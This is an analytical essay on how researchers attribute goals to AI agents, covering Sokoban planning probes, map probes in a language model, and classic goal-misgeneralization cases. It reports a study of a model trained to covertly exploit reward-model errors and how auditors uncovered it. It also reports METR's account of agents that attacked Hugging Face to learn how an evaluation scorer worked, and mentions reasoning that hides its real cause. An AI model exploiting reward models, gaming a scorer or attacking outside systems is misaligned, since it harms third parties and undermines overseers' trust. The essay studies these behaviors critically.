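The maze study found information about where the agent was heading, but not about how it worked out its route. Research on the puzzle game Sokoban has revealed much more about how an agent does this. In Sokoban, the player has to get four boxes onto four target squares and can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has a memory and runs its layers several times before each move. Its designers did not build in a model of the game or a search procedure, but it solves more levels if experimenters make it wait for a few steps at the start. It may be using the extra time to plan, though complicated heuristics might also produce that effect.

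Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activations. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction, and whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Linear probes that read the network's activations at one square did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the activations contained information about future moves in a simple form that the board did not provide.

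The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and some disappear when they ran into an obstacle. Making the agent wait for five steps made the arrows better predictions of what it later did.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, they made levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the activations by adding the direction $w_k$ that a probe uses to detect answer k:

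$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the network's state at square (x, y). They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used random directions of similar size as a baseline, and 200 levels of each type.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
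| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits redirected the agent in about 30% of levels, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it. The 56.2% in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem without this baseline. The other results are far enough above the baseline to show that the agent uses the plans.

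These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult standard levels, using their own trained copy of the network. The probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also trained probes for the next box and the next target. In the table below, the F1 score measures how well a probe predicts, out of 100. The average effect is how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. For the best case, they tried all the alternatives and counted a success if any worked.

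| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target is the closest thing in this list to the agent's current goal, and editing it had the least effect. That could mean the network does not choose its moves by first selecting a target, or the probe, the least accurate of the four, may have found the wrong direction to edit.

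Taufeeque and colleagues needed the best-case measure because the network did not follow certain edits. It avoided pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave the wall to reach a target. When they stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually produced a better one. An agent that evaluates plans by whether the boxes can still reach the targets would do the same. But they suggest that the edits failed simply because they changed only one square, while the neighboring squares still held the old plan.

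They also explained a habit that looks like incompetence. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. The decoded plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making the network wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent was apparently moving in circles to get more computing time. An observer who compared its moves with the optimal ones would have counted the circles as evidence against its pursuing a goal.

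### Did anyone find the goal, or only the plan?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a largely overlapping team, reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, where they worked out much of the planning mechanism from the network's weights.

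Researchers labeled each of the network's 96 channels by hand and found 59 that store planned paths. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the network plans to push a box to the right from there. Preventing these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

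The plan develops as follows:

1. The network marks the first few moves next to each box and the last few moves next to each target.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
4. If two paths lead in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

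The experimenters tested the third step by turning the negative values at obstacles positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across many levels, this edit kept the neighboring part of the plan from being erased in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones. The experimenters also found similar structures in four other networks they trained separately.

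Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this that the network is a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and that its path activations work like a learned value function. Strong activations override weak ones, and information about targets and obstacles spreads along the paths. But they acknowledge that these values do not track the reward very closely. Shorter solutions earn more reward, but the activations contain no measure of path length. The network usually finds short paths, but only because they connect sooner.

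They demonstrated this with a level that had a path of 7 squares and one of 13. When they started the network with both paths complete to within two squares of the target, it chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. So the network's rule for choosing between plans agrees with the reward in normal play but not in a specially prepared state. In this respect the rule resembles a proxy goal, though it is small and harmless.

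Whether the researchers found the network's goal depends on how one defines a goal. The network compares paths, and eight of its channels mostly represent targets, sometimes along with boxes or the agent. One could say that its goal is to connect boxes to targets, but this goal is spread over the weights that start paths at targets and select the strongest path, rather than stored as a separate objective that the planner uses. Someone who requires an explicitly represented objective could accept that the network plans without accepting that it has a goal.

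It is also unclear which goal the network has. In the picture it receives, empty targets are red pixels, so "push boxes onto targets" and "push boxes onto red squares" lead to the same plans in every ordinary level. The weights that start paths at targets respond to color, so the network would probably also plan routes to a red square that did not count as a target, though this is a deduction rather than a reported result. Even a detailed account of a planner can leave the goal ambiguous, but it helps researchers see which part of the network to test. Taufeeque and colleagues describe identifying a model's goal as a task for further research. They also cannot yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why tiny irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan.

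### A language model's blurred map

Large language models are much harder to analyze in this way. Arghal and colleagues examined the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes collected useless keys in their text grids. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions do not always override this association.

For the internal analysis, they took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They gave these to a probe along with the coordinates of one cell, and the probe classified the cell as open, a wall, the agent or the goal. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, reaching 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred, often marking several cells around the agent and the goal, and they showed walls poorly. But the top prediction for the agent's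 or the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even on 15 × 15 grids.

The blur might explain some of the model's mistakes, since a bad move on the real grid could be a good move on the model's inaccurate map. To check this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many of the failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues adjusted for limited capabilities in a similar way, by scoring models against what they were able to do.

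### Could any blurred map excuse as many mistakes?

A wrong map can make a bad move look correct by chance. If the grid is open and the goal is up and to the right, moving left is a mistake, but it looks correct on a map that puts the goal to the agent's left. A randomly placed goal would be on that side nearly half the time. The decoded maps are better than random, so they should make fewer mistakes look correct by chance, but this would still happen easily when the goal is only a column or two away.

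The right comparison would be with copies of the real grid in which the agent and the goal are moved by random errors about as large as those in the decoded maps. The decoded maps would explain something about the model if these artificial maps accounted for 30% of the wrong moves, but nothing if they accounted for 58%. Arghal and colleagues do not report this comparison, or one with completely random maps.

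In grids with few walls, 88.4% of the agent's wrong moves were best moves on the decoded map, compared with only 37.4% in the most maze-like grids. This gives some reason for concern, because we would expect such a difference if many of the wrong moves fit the map by chance. Open grids usually have two best moves, and mazes have fewer. Walls may also be hard to decode, which would make the maps least reliable where walls matter most.

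The appendix contains a related check on the moves that were wrong on the decoded map. Between 61.1% and 86.6% of these were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of all the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% were right on the decoded map. So when a move was right on only one of the two, it was more often right on the real grid.

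So the decoded map is probably a less accurate version of the information the model uses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing each blurred map to a single position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed three to ten candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But adding candidates makes more moves count as correct regardless of what the model represents, so this result needs a control too.

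They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Their best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Guessing at random among four moves would succeed in about 0.1% of cases, but this is a weak baseline because paths in a grid often continue in the same direction. In Sokoban, by contrast, probes predicted most box moves 50 steps ahead.

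### Information that can be read but not edited

To test whether the model uses the decoded information, Arghal and colleagues copied activations between two versions of a 7 × 7 grid that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs of grids that had different best moves and for which the model chose a best move both times. Copying activations from a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Copying all the layers at once always changed the move, but only when they copied at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. In a control where both grids had the same best move, copying did not change the model's move in any of 144 runs.

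The result for all layers does not show where the model represents the goal's position. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to giving the model the other grid to read, and replacing them just before the answer is close to giving it the other answer. The study supports the claim that information about the goal can be decoded from the model's activations, but not the claim that the model uses that information. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open problem and suspect that the information is spread across layers.

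It is also unclear how much a decoded goal position would reveal about the model's own goals. The prompt specifies which square is the goal, and a model that processed the prompt correctly but was not disposed to follow it would also need to represent that square's location. The model's attraction to keys looks more like a proxy goal, because no one instructed it to seek them. The map probes had no category for keys, so they cannot show whether the model represented the key as something to collect. One could train a probe on grids with keys, remove what it detects, and see whether the model still takes the detour.

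### Looking for a goal that someone planted

In all these studies, nobody knew in advance what goal, if any, the agent had. If a probe finds no goal, the agent may not have one, or the probe may have missed it. One way to address this problem is to give a model a known objective and see whether other people can find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit mistakes made by reward models. Companies often use reward models in training to predict how highly people would rate a response. The researchers first taught the language model about a set of these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that it had only been told about. A goal of producing whatever reward models were said to rate highly predicted this new behavior, while a collection of separately trained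 habits would not have spread to new cases.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and three of them found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behavior with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective. This suggests that access to the training data and the model's internals helps. But the successful teams also used behavioral evidence, and with four teams using several methods each, the experiment cannot show how much any one method contributed.

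Testing a method on a model with a planted objective can show that the method is able to find that kind of goal. To learn how often the method reports a goal that isn't there, investigators must also examine models with nothing planted in them. The kind of goal matters too. Marks and colleagues' model had learned about its objective from text, so investigators had written material to search for and probably features that people could recognize and name. They would have neither with a maze agent that has learned to go to the corner.

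A similar test for maze agents would take fairly few resources. An experimenter could reward some agents for reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze and others for reaching the corner, with cheese present but unrewarded. A third group could learn to imitate a fixed rule, such as following the right-hand wall. Researchers who did not know how each agent was trained would then try to sort the agents into these groups from their activations. If they found cheese-tracking channels in agents never rewarded for reaching cheese, such channels would be much weaker evidence of a goal than they now appear to be.

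## How the criterion changes which results count as misgeneralization

Researchers have studied few of the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization as closely as the maze agent that usually went to the cheese. For most of these cases, the evidence is a description of what the agent did, and whether that behavior counts as pursuing a wrong goal depends on the criterion. The verdict in each of the next four cases depends on a different criterion.

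### Surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes with fewer keys than chests. In testing, the mazes had twice as many keys as the agent needed, but it still tended to collect them all. Opening a chest uses up a key, so in a maze with k keys and c chests, the agent can open at most min(k, c) chests.

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward in testing, but collecting surplus keys only takes the agent time. Training discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of a chest by 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. An agent that collected every key and then opened every chest would lose little reward. It would lose much more if it never got back to the chests, as sometimes happened when it tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory. Langosco and colleagues report that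 the agent earned much less in the test mazes than in the training mazes. However, the number of chests it could open, min(k, c), may also differ between them, so the drop doesn't show how much reward the agent lost by collecting surplus keys.

In this case, the classification depends on which description better predicts the agent's behavior. The agent's attempts to collect the keys displayed in its inventory fit a rule of approaching anything that looks like a key better than they fit a goal of collecting keys. Ngo and colleagues cite the case as competent, goal-directed collecting, but they do not mention these attempts. Someone who compared the two descriptions over whole episodes, as Orseau and colleagues' method requires, might well classify the system as a device rather than an agent.

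### Shields with no monsters left

In Monster Gridworld, a game designed by Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Shields earn no points, so the best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterward.

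Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters. They then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random.

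However, the 25-step agents did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place the agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between preferring shields only when there are monsters, as intended, and always preferring them, so a goal can misgeneralize by degree.

One could measure the degree by supposing that an agent values an apple at 1 and a shield at λ, even with no monsters left. The intended goal corresponds to λ = 0. If the agent goes for whatever offers the most value per step, it will choose a shield $d_s$ steps away over an apple $d_a$ steps away when

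$$\frac{\lambda}{d_s}>\frac{1}{d_a},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda>\frac{d_s}{d_a}$$

An experimenter could put one apple and one shield in an otherwise empty grid and vary the distances. An agent that chose a shield 2 steps away over an apple 4 steps away, but chose the apple when both were 3 steps away, would have a λ between 0.5 and 1. Nobody has reported such a test.

Whether this case counts depends on which goals one allows when judging goal consistency. If one allows only the two ends of the spectrum, the agents' behavior fits neither. If one allows mixtures, some λ will probably fit, but an adjustable weight makes it easier to fit a goal to almost any behavior. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as "collect apples and shields", which is a mixture. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would allow mixtures too, but it requires the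 agent to do very badly by the intended standard, so an agent with a small λ would not qualify, however consistently it pursued its mixture.

For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents, excluded the best and the worst, and published the average results for the other eight. An average in the middle of the spectrum could mean that every agent overvalued shields somewhat, or that some agents always preferred shields while others had learned the intended goal. In the second case, individual agents may not have misgeneralized by degree. Separate results for each agent would show which is true.

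### A forest cut down too fast

Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, has no separate test. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid with ten trees gets 1 point for each tree it chops, and it keeps learning in a world that nobody resets. If n trees are standing, and n is less than 10, the chance that a new tree appears at each step is

$$r(n)=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

A new tree appears after an average of about 3.5 steps when nine trees are standing, about 12 steps when one is, and a million steps when none are. The agent therefore does best by chopping less when trees are scarce and sparing the last one.

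The agent learned in 256 copies of this world at once. At first it moved at random and chopped few trees. As it improved, its reward rose, and it began chopping even where only one to three trees remained. It deforested most of the worlds and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when there were seven or more trees. In other runs, the experimenters set the minimum growth rate to zero, and the forests never recovered.

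Shah and colleagues count the deforestation in Tree Gridworld as goal misgeneralization. Until then, getting better at chopping had always increased the agent's reward, so its experience fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The classification depends on whether the agent was able to achieve the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. The reward was always 1 point per tree, but the agent had apparently not learned how trees grow back. By that division, the deforestation looks more like a capability failure.

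The long delay before the agent recovered is weak evidence for this, because a world without trees gives an agent almost nothing to learn from. A fairer test would be to copy the agent just before the collapse, train the copy briefly in worlds with a few trees, and see whether it learns restraint much faster than a new agent.

The agent's eventual restraint may not have been the pursuit of a goal either. To measure how eagerly it chopped, Shah and colleagues compared its total reward ρ over 200 steps with the rewards of a random agent and of one that chopped greedily:

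$$\text{affinity}=\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}-\rho_{\text{random}}}{\rho_{\text{greedy}}-\rho_{\text{random}}}$$

In these evaluations, every felled tree grew back immediately, so chopping did no harm. The agent still held back when there were six trees or fewer. It may not have been able to tell that tree growth had changed, but a rule of leaving trees alone when there are few predicts its behavior as well as a goal of keeping the forest alive.

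### Following a bad guide

The agent that followed an "anti-expert" to colored spheres in the wrong order came from a separate research project, so Shah and colleagues found this failure rather than designing it. They tested the agent 100 times with each kind of partner, in worlds 32 meters square with five spheres. It lost points for each wrong sphere, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

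Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be able to find the right order by itself, but the only capabilities they list are traversing the environment and imitating another agent.

Even if the agent had the missing capability, whether its behavior counts as misgeneralization would depend on how it responded to changed outcomes. Following the partner no longer earned reward, and the agent had enough information to detect this. If reward is the relevant outcome, the agent behaved like an animal acting out of habit. But if the relevant outcome is staying with the partner, that outcome hadn't changed, because the agent could still achieve it.

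The agent might also have been using its partner as a guide to the right order, falsely believing it was reliable. One could test this by removing the anti-expert partway through. An agent whose goal was to stay with its partner would have nothing left to pursue, while one that had been using the partner as a guide should continue in the wrong order from memory. Partners sometimes disappeared during training, and the agent learned to continue in the order it remembered. But Shah and colleagues turned off these disappearances for the test, so their results do not distinguish the two explanations.

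Probing the network for the partner's position would not help much. Part of the training explicitly taught the network to predict that position, so the network would probably encode it whether or not following the partner was a goal.

### The criteria side by side

The table applies five criteria to these four cases and also to CoinRun, the maze agent whose cheese was always in the corner, and Gopher's redundant questions. An asterisk marks a judgment deduced from the published descriptions rather than made by the experimenters.

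| Case | Is the behavior consistent with another goal? | Does the goal predict better than a device? | Could it achieve the intended goal? | How does it respond to changed outcomes? | Is there an internal goal representation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Yes: move right | Not tested | Not tested | Runs on through a permeable wall, which a goal and a rule both predict* | Critic values the end wall; actor not tested |
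| Maze agent | Yes: reach the corner | Not tested | Not tested | Finds new routes in new mazes, which favors a goal* | Not tested in this agent |
| Keys and Chests | Yes: collect keys | Not tested; the inventory favors a rule* | Probably: it still opens chests* | Collects worthless keys, so keys are not only a means* | Not tested |
| Monster Gridworld | Partly: a mixture of apples and shields | Not tested | Probably: it still collects apples* | Collects useless shields, though not exclusively* | Not tested |
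| Tree Gridworld | Yes, to a degree: chop as fast as possible | Not tested | Doubtful: it had not learned how trees grow back* | Chops the last trees, with little experience of the result* | Not tested |
| Cultural transmission (the anti-expert) | Yes: follow the partner | Not tested | Not tested | Ignores lost points, but the relevant outcome is unclear* | Not tested |
| Gopher | Yes: ask at least once, then compute | Not tested; a goal and a rule predict the same questions* | Probably: it computes answers after asking* | Not tested | Not tested |

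### How many cases are there?

All seven cases count as misgeneralization if consistency with a goal is enough, with some doubt about Monster Gridworld. If the criterion requires a demonstrated predictive advantage, or a goal representation in the network that chooses the actions, none of them count, because nobody has run those tests on these agents.

Which results count also depends on what "low reward" means. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define it and that Shah and colleagues do not formally specify a reference value, although they show a random policy for comparison in two of their games. The CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in 59% of test levels. That is low compared with an agent that goes for the coin wherever it is, but not if the threshold is half the best possible score.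 If "low" means worse than acting at random, the agent that followed the anti-expert qualifies, but the CoinRun agent presumably doesn't, because random button presses would rarely get a character across a level.

Shah and colleagues' standard doesn't require the system to be an agent. They include an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. All the training pictures of wolves had snow in them, and the classifier then labeled any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues say one can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. If having a goal requires responding to the effects of one's choices, the classifier has no goal, because its answers don't affect what it sees. Langosco and colleagues say it is difficult to distinguish capability failures from goal failures in systems that learn from labeled examples. Many classifiers rely on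 accidental features like snow, so including them would greatly increase the number of cases.

Even with an agreed definition of a goal, classifying a result as misgeneralization requires knowing whether the training feedback was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of misgeneralization. The model may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have favored such advice, in which case the feedback would have been incorrect.

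To find out how common goal misgeneralization is, Shah and colleagues propose estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to it when varied, rather than collecting examples designed to show it. The criterion would affect this fraction too. Suppose an experimenter varies 20 features and the agent competently does the wrong thing in 6 cases, but brief tuning shows that it was capable of the intended task in only 4 of those 6. The rate is 30% if competence at any task is enough, and 20% if the agent must also have been capable of the intended task.

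Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well when doing so serves those goals. Definitions that require bad behavior in testing would not count such a system as misgeneralizing, so a low rate of misgeneralization under those definitions would not necessarily be reassuring.

### Choosing a remedy

The diagnosis matters most when the remedy is to make the agent more capable, because Ngo and colleagues see a danger in giving a better world model to a planner with a wrong goal. In CoinRun, a planner that aimed for the end wall would die less often on its way past the coin if it had a better model of the monsters. In Tree Gridworld, a better model would be the right remedy if the agent didn't know how trees grow back, but if the agent had come to value fast chopping for its own sake, a better model might just help it find the last tree sooner.

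*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims that agents that propose their own targets show less of both kinds of failure when they better estimate whether they can reach those targets. Better estimates improve the agent's planning and help it reject problematic targets. However, this remedy works only for wrong targets that are also unreachable. If an agent wrongly aimed for the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, that target would pass a feasibility check because the agent can reach it.

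Other remedies depend less on the diagnosis. Training on 100-step episodes stopped the shield collecting, and the creators of the agent that followed the anti-expert suggest training with a wider range of partners. The main difficulty with more varied training is anticipating what to vary. Because such training can correct a wrong goal, replace a heuristic or teach a missing skill, its success does not show which of these was the problem.

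Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several models that all do well in training and deferring to a human when they disagree. No one has to decide whether the models have goals, but the method works only if the models differ. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behavior across multiple random seeds, so a group of CoinRun agents that differed only in their seeds might all run past the coin without deferring to a human.

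### Predicting what an agent will do next

People attribute goals partly to predict behavior in situations nobody has tried. Brown and Young make such predictions for their maze agents without settling whether the agents have goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a few numbers that determine its preferences, then simulates how training would change those numbers. The method takes the agent's training history as input, and it also works for types of history that Brown and Young did not use to fit it.

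For an agent that trains on one object, let p be the modeled probability that it reaches the object before time runs out. The simulation adjusts the numbers to increase

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The second term rewards uncertainty, and τ sets its weight. J is highest when $p=1/(1+e^{-1/\tau})$, so with τ = 0.25 the simulated agent ends up reaching the object about 98% of the time.

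A simplified version shows why the order of training matters. Suppose an object's attraction is the sum of the attractions of its color and shape. Training raises both equally until the total reaches 1.

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

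Red is already attractive when the second stage begins, so the agent develops less of a preference for the new shape. Brown and Young observed that their trained agents' preferences for features shared by the two objects grew stronger, while their preferences for new features grew less. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's preferences significantly.

These predictions hold equally well whether an agent has a goal or is merely attracted to certain features. The two explanations predict different behavior when a familiar route stops working or an object stops being worth reaching, but experimenters have mostly not tested such changes in the cases in the table.

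### A motive inferred from actions and written reasoning

Outside such games, investigators may have to attribute a motive after the fact. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

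The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. It is behavioral in the sense that it comes from what the agents did and wrote, not from their activations, but it is much richer than a record of moves in a game. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which makes it less likely that they were looking for legitimate solutions.

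The agents' written reasoning is also evidence about their beliefs. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Someone who saw only the agents' actions and the real scorer might have attributed a different motive to them. An observer can always explain a CoinRun agent's behavior with a different combination of belief and desire, but the written reasoning here leaves fewer combinations that fit.

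A model's written reasoning is evidence of its goal only if it reflects what drove the behavior. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which language models saw examples where the correct answer was always "A". This pattern led the models to give wrong answers, which they justified with plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

There was also too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. METR warns that the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is a particular problem for attributing motives, because the analysis may repeat an agent's own account of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack.

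METR could not query the main model involved, so it could not test whether the agents would have done the same things if they had stood to gain something different. It also did not investigate whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training. The finding is therefore about what the agents were pursuing in one episode, where understanding the scorer was presumably a means to a passing score. It does not establish that they had a lasting goal or that the episode was goal misgeneralization. Establishing misgeneralization would require knowing what training had rewarded. If training had rewarded passing scores however the agents obtained them, the episode would be closer to specification gaming.
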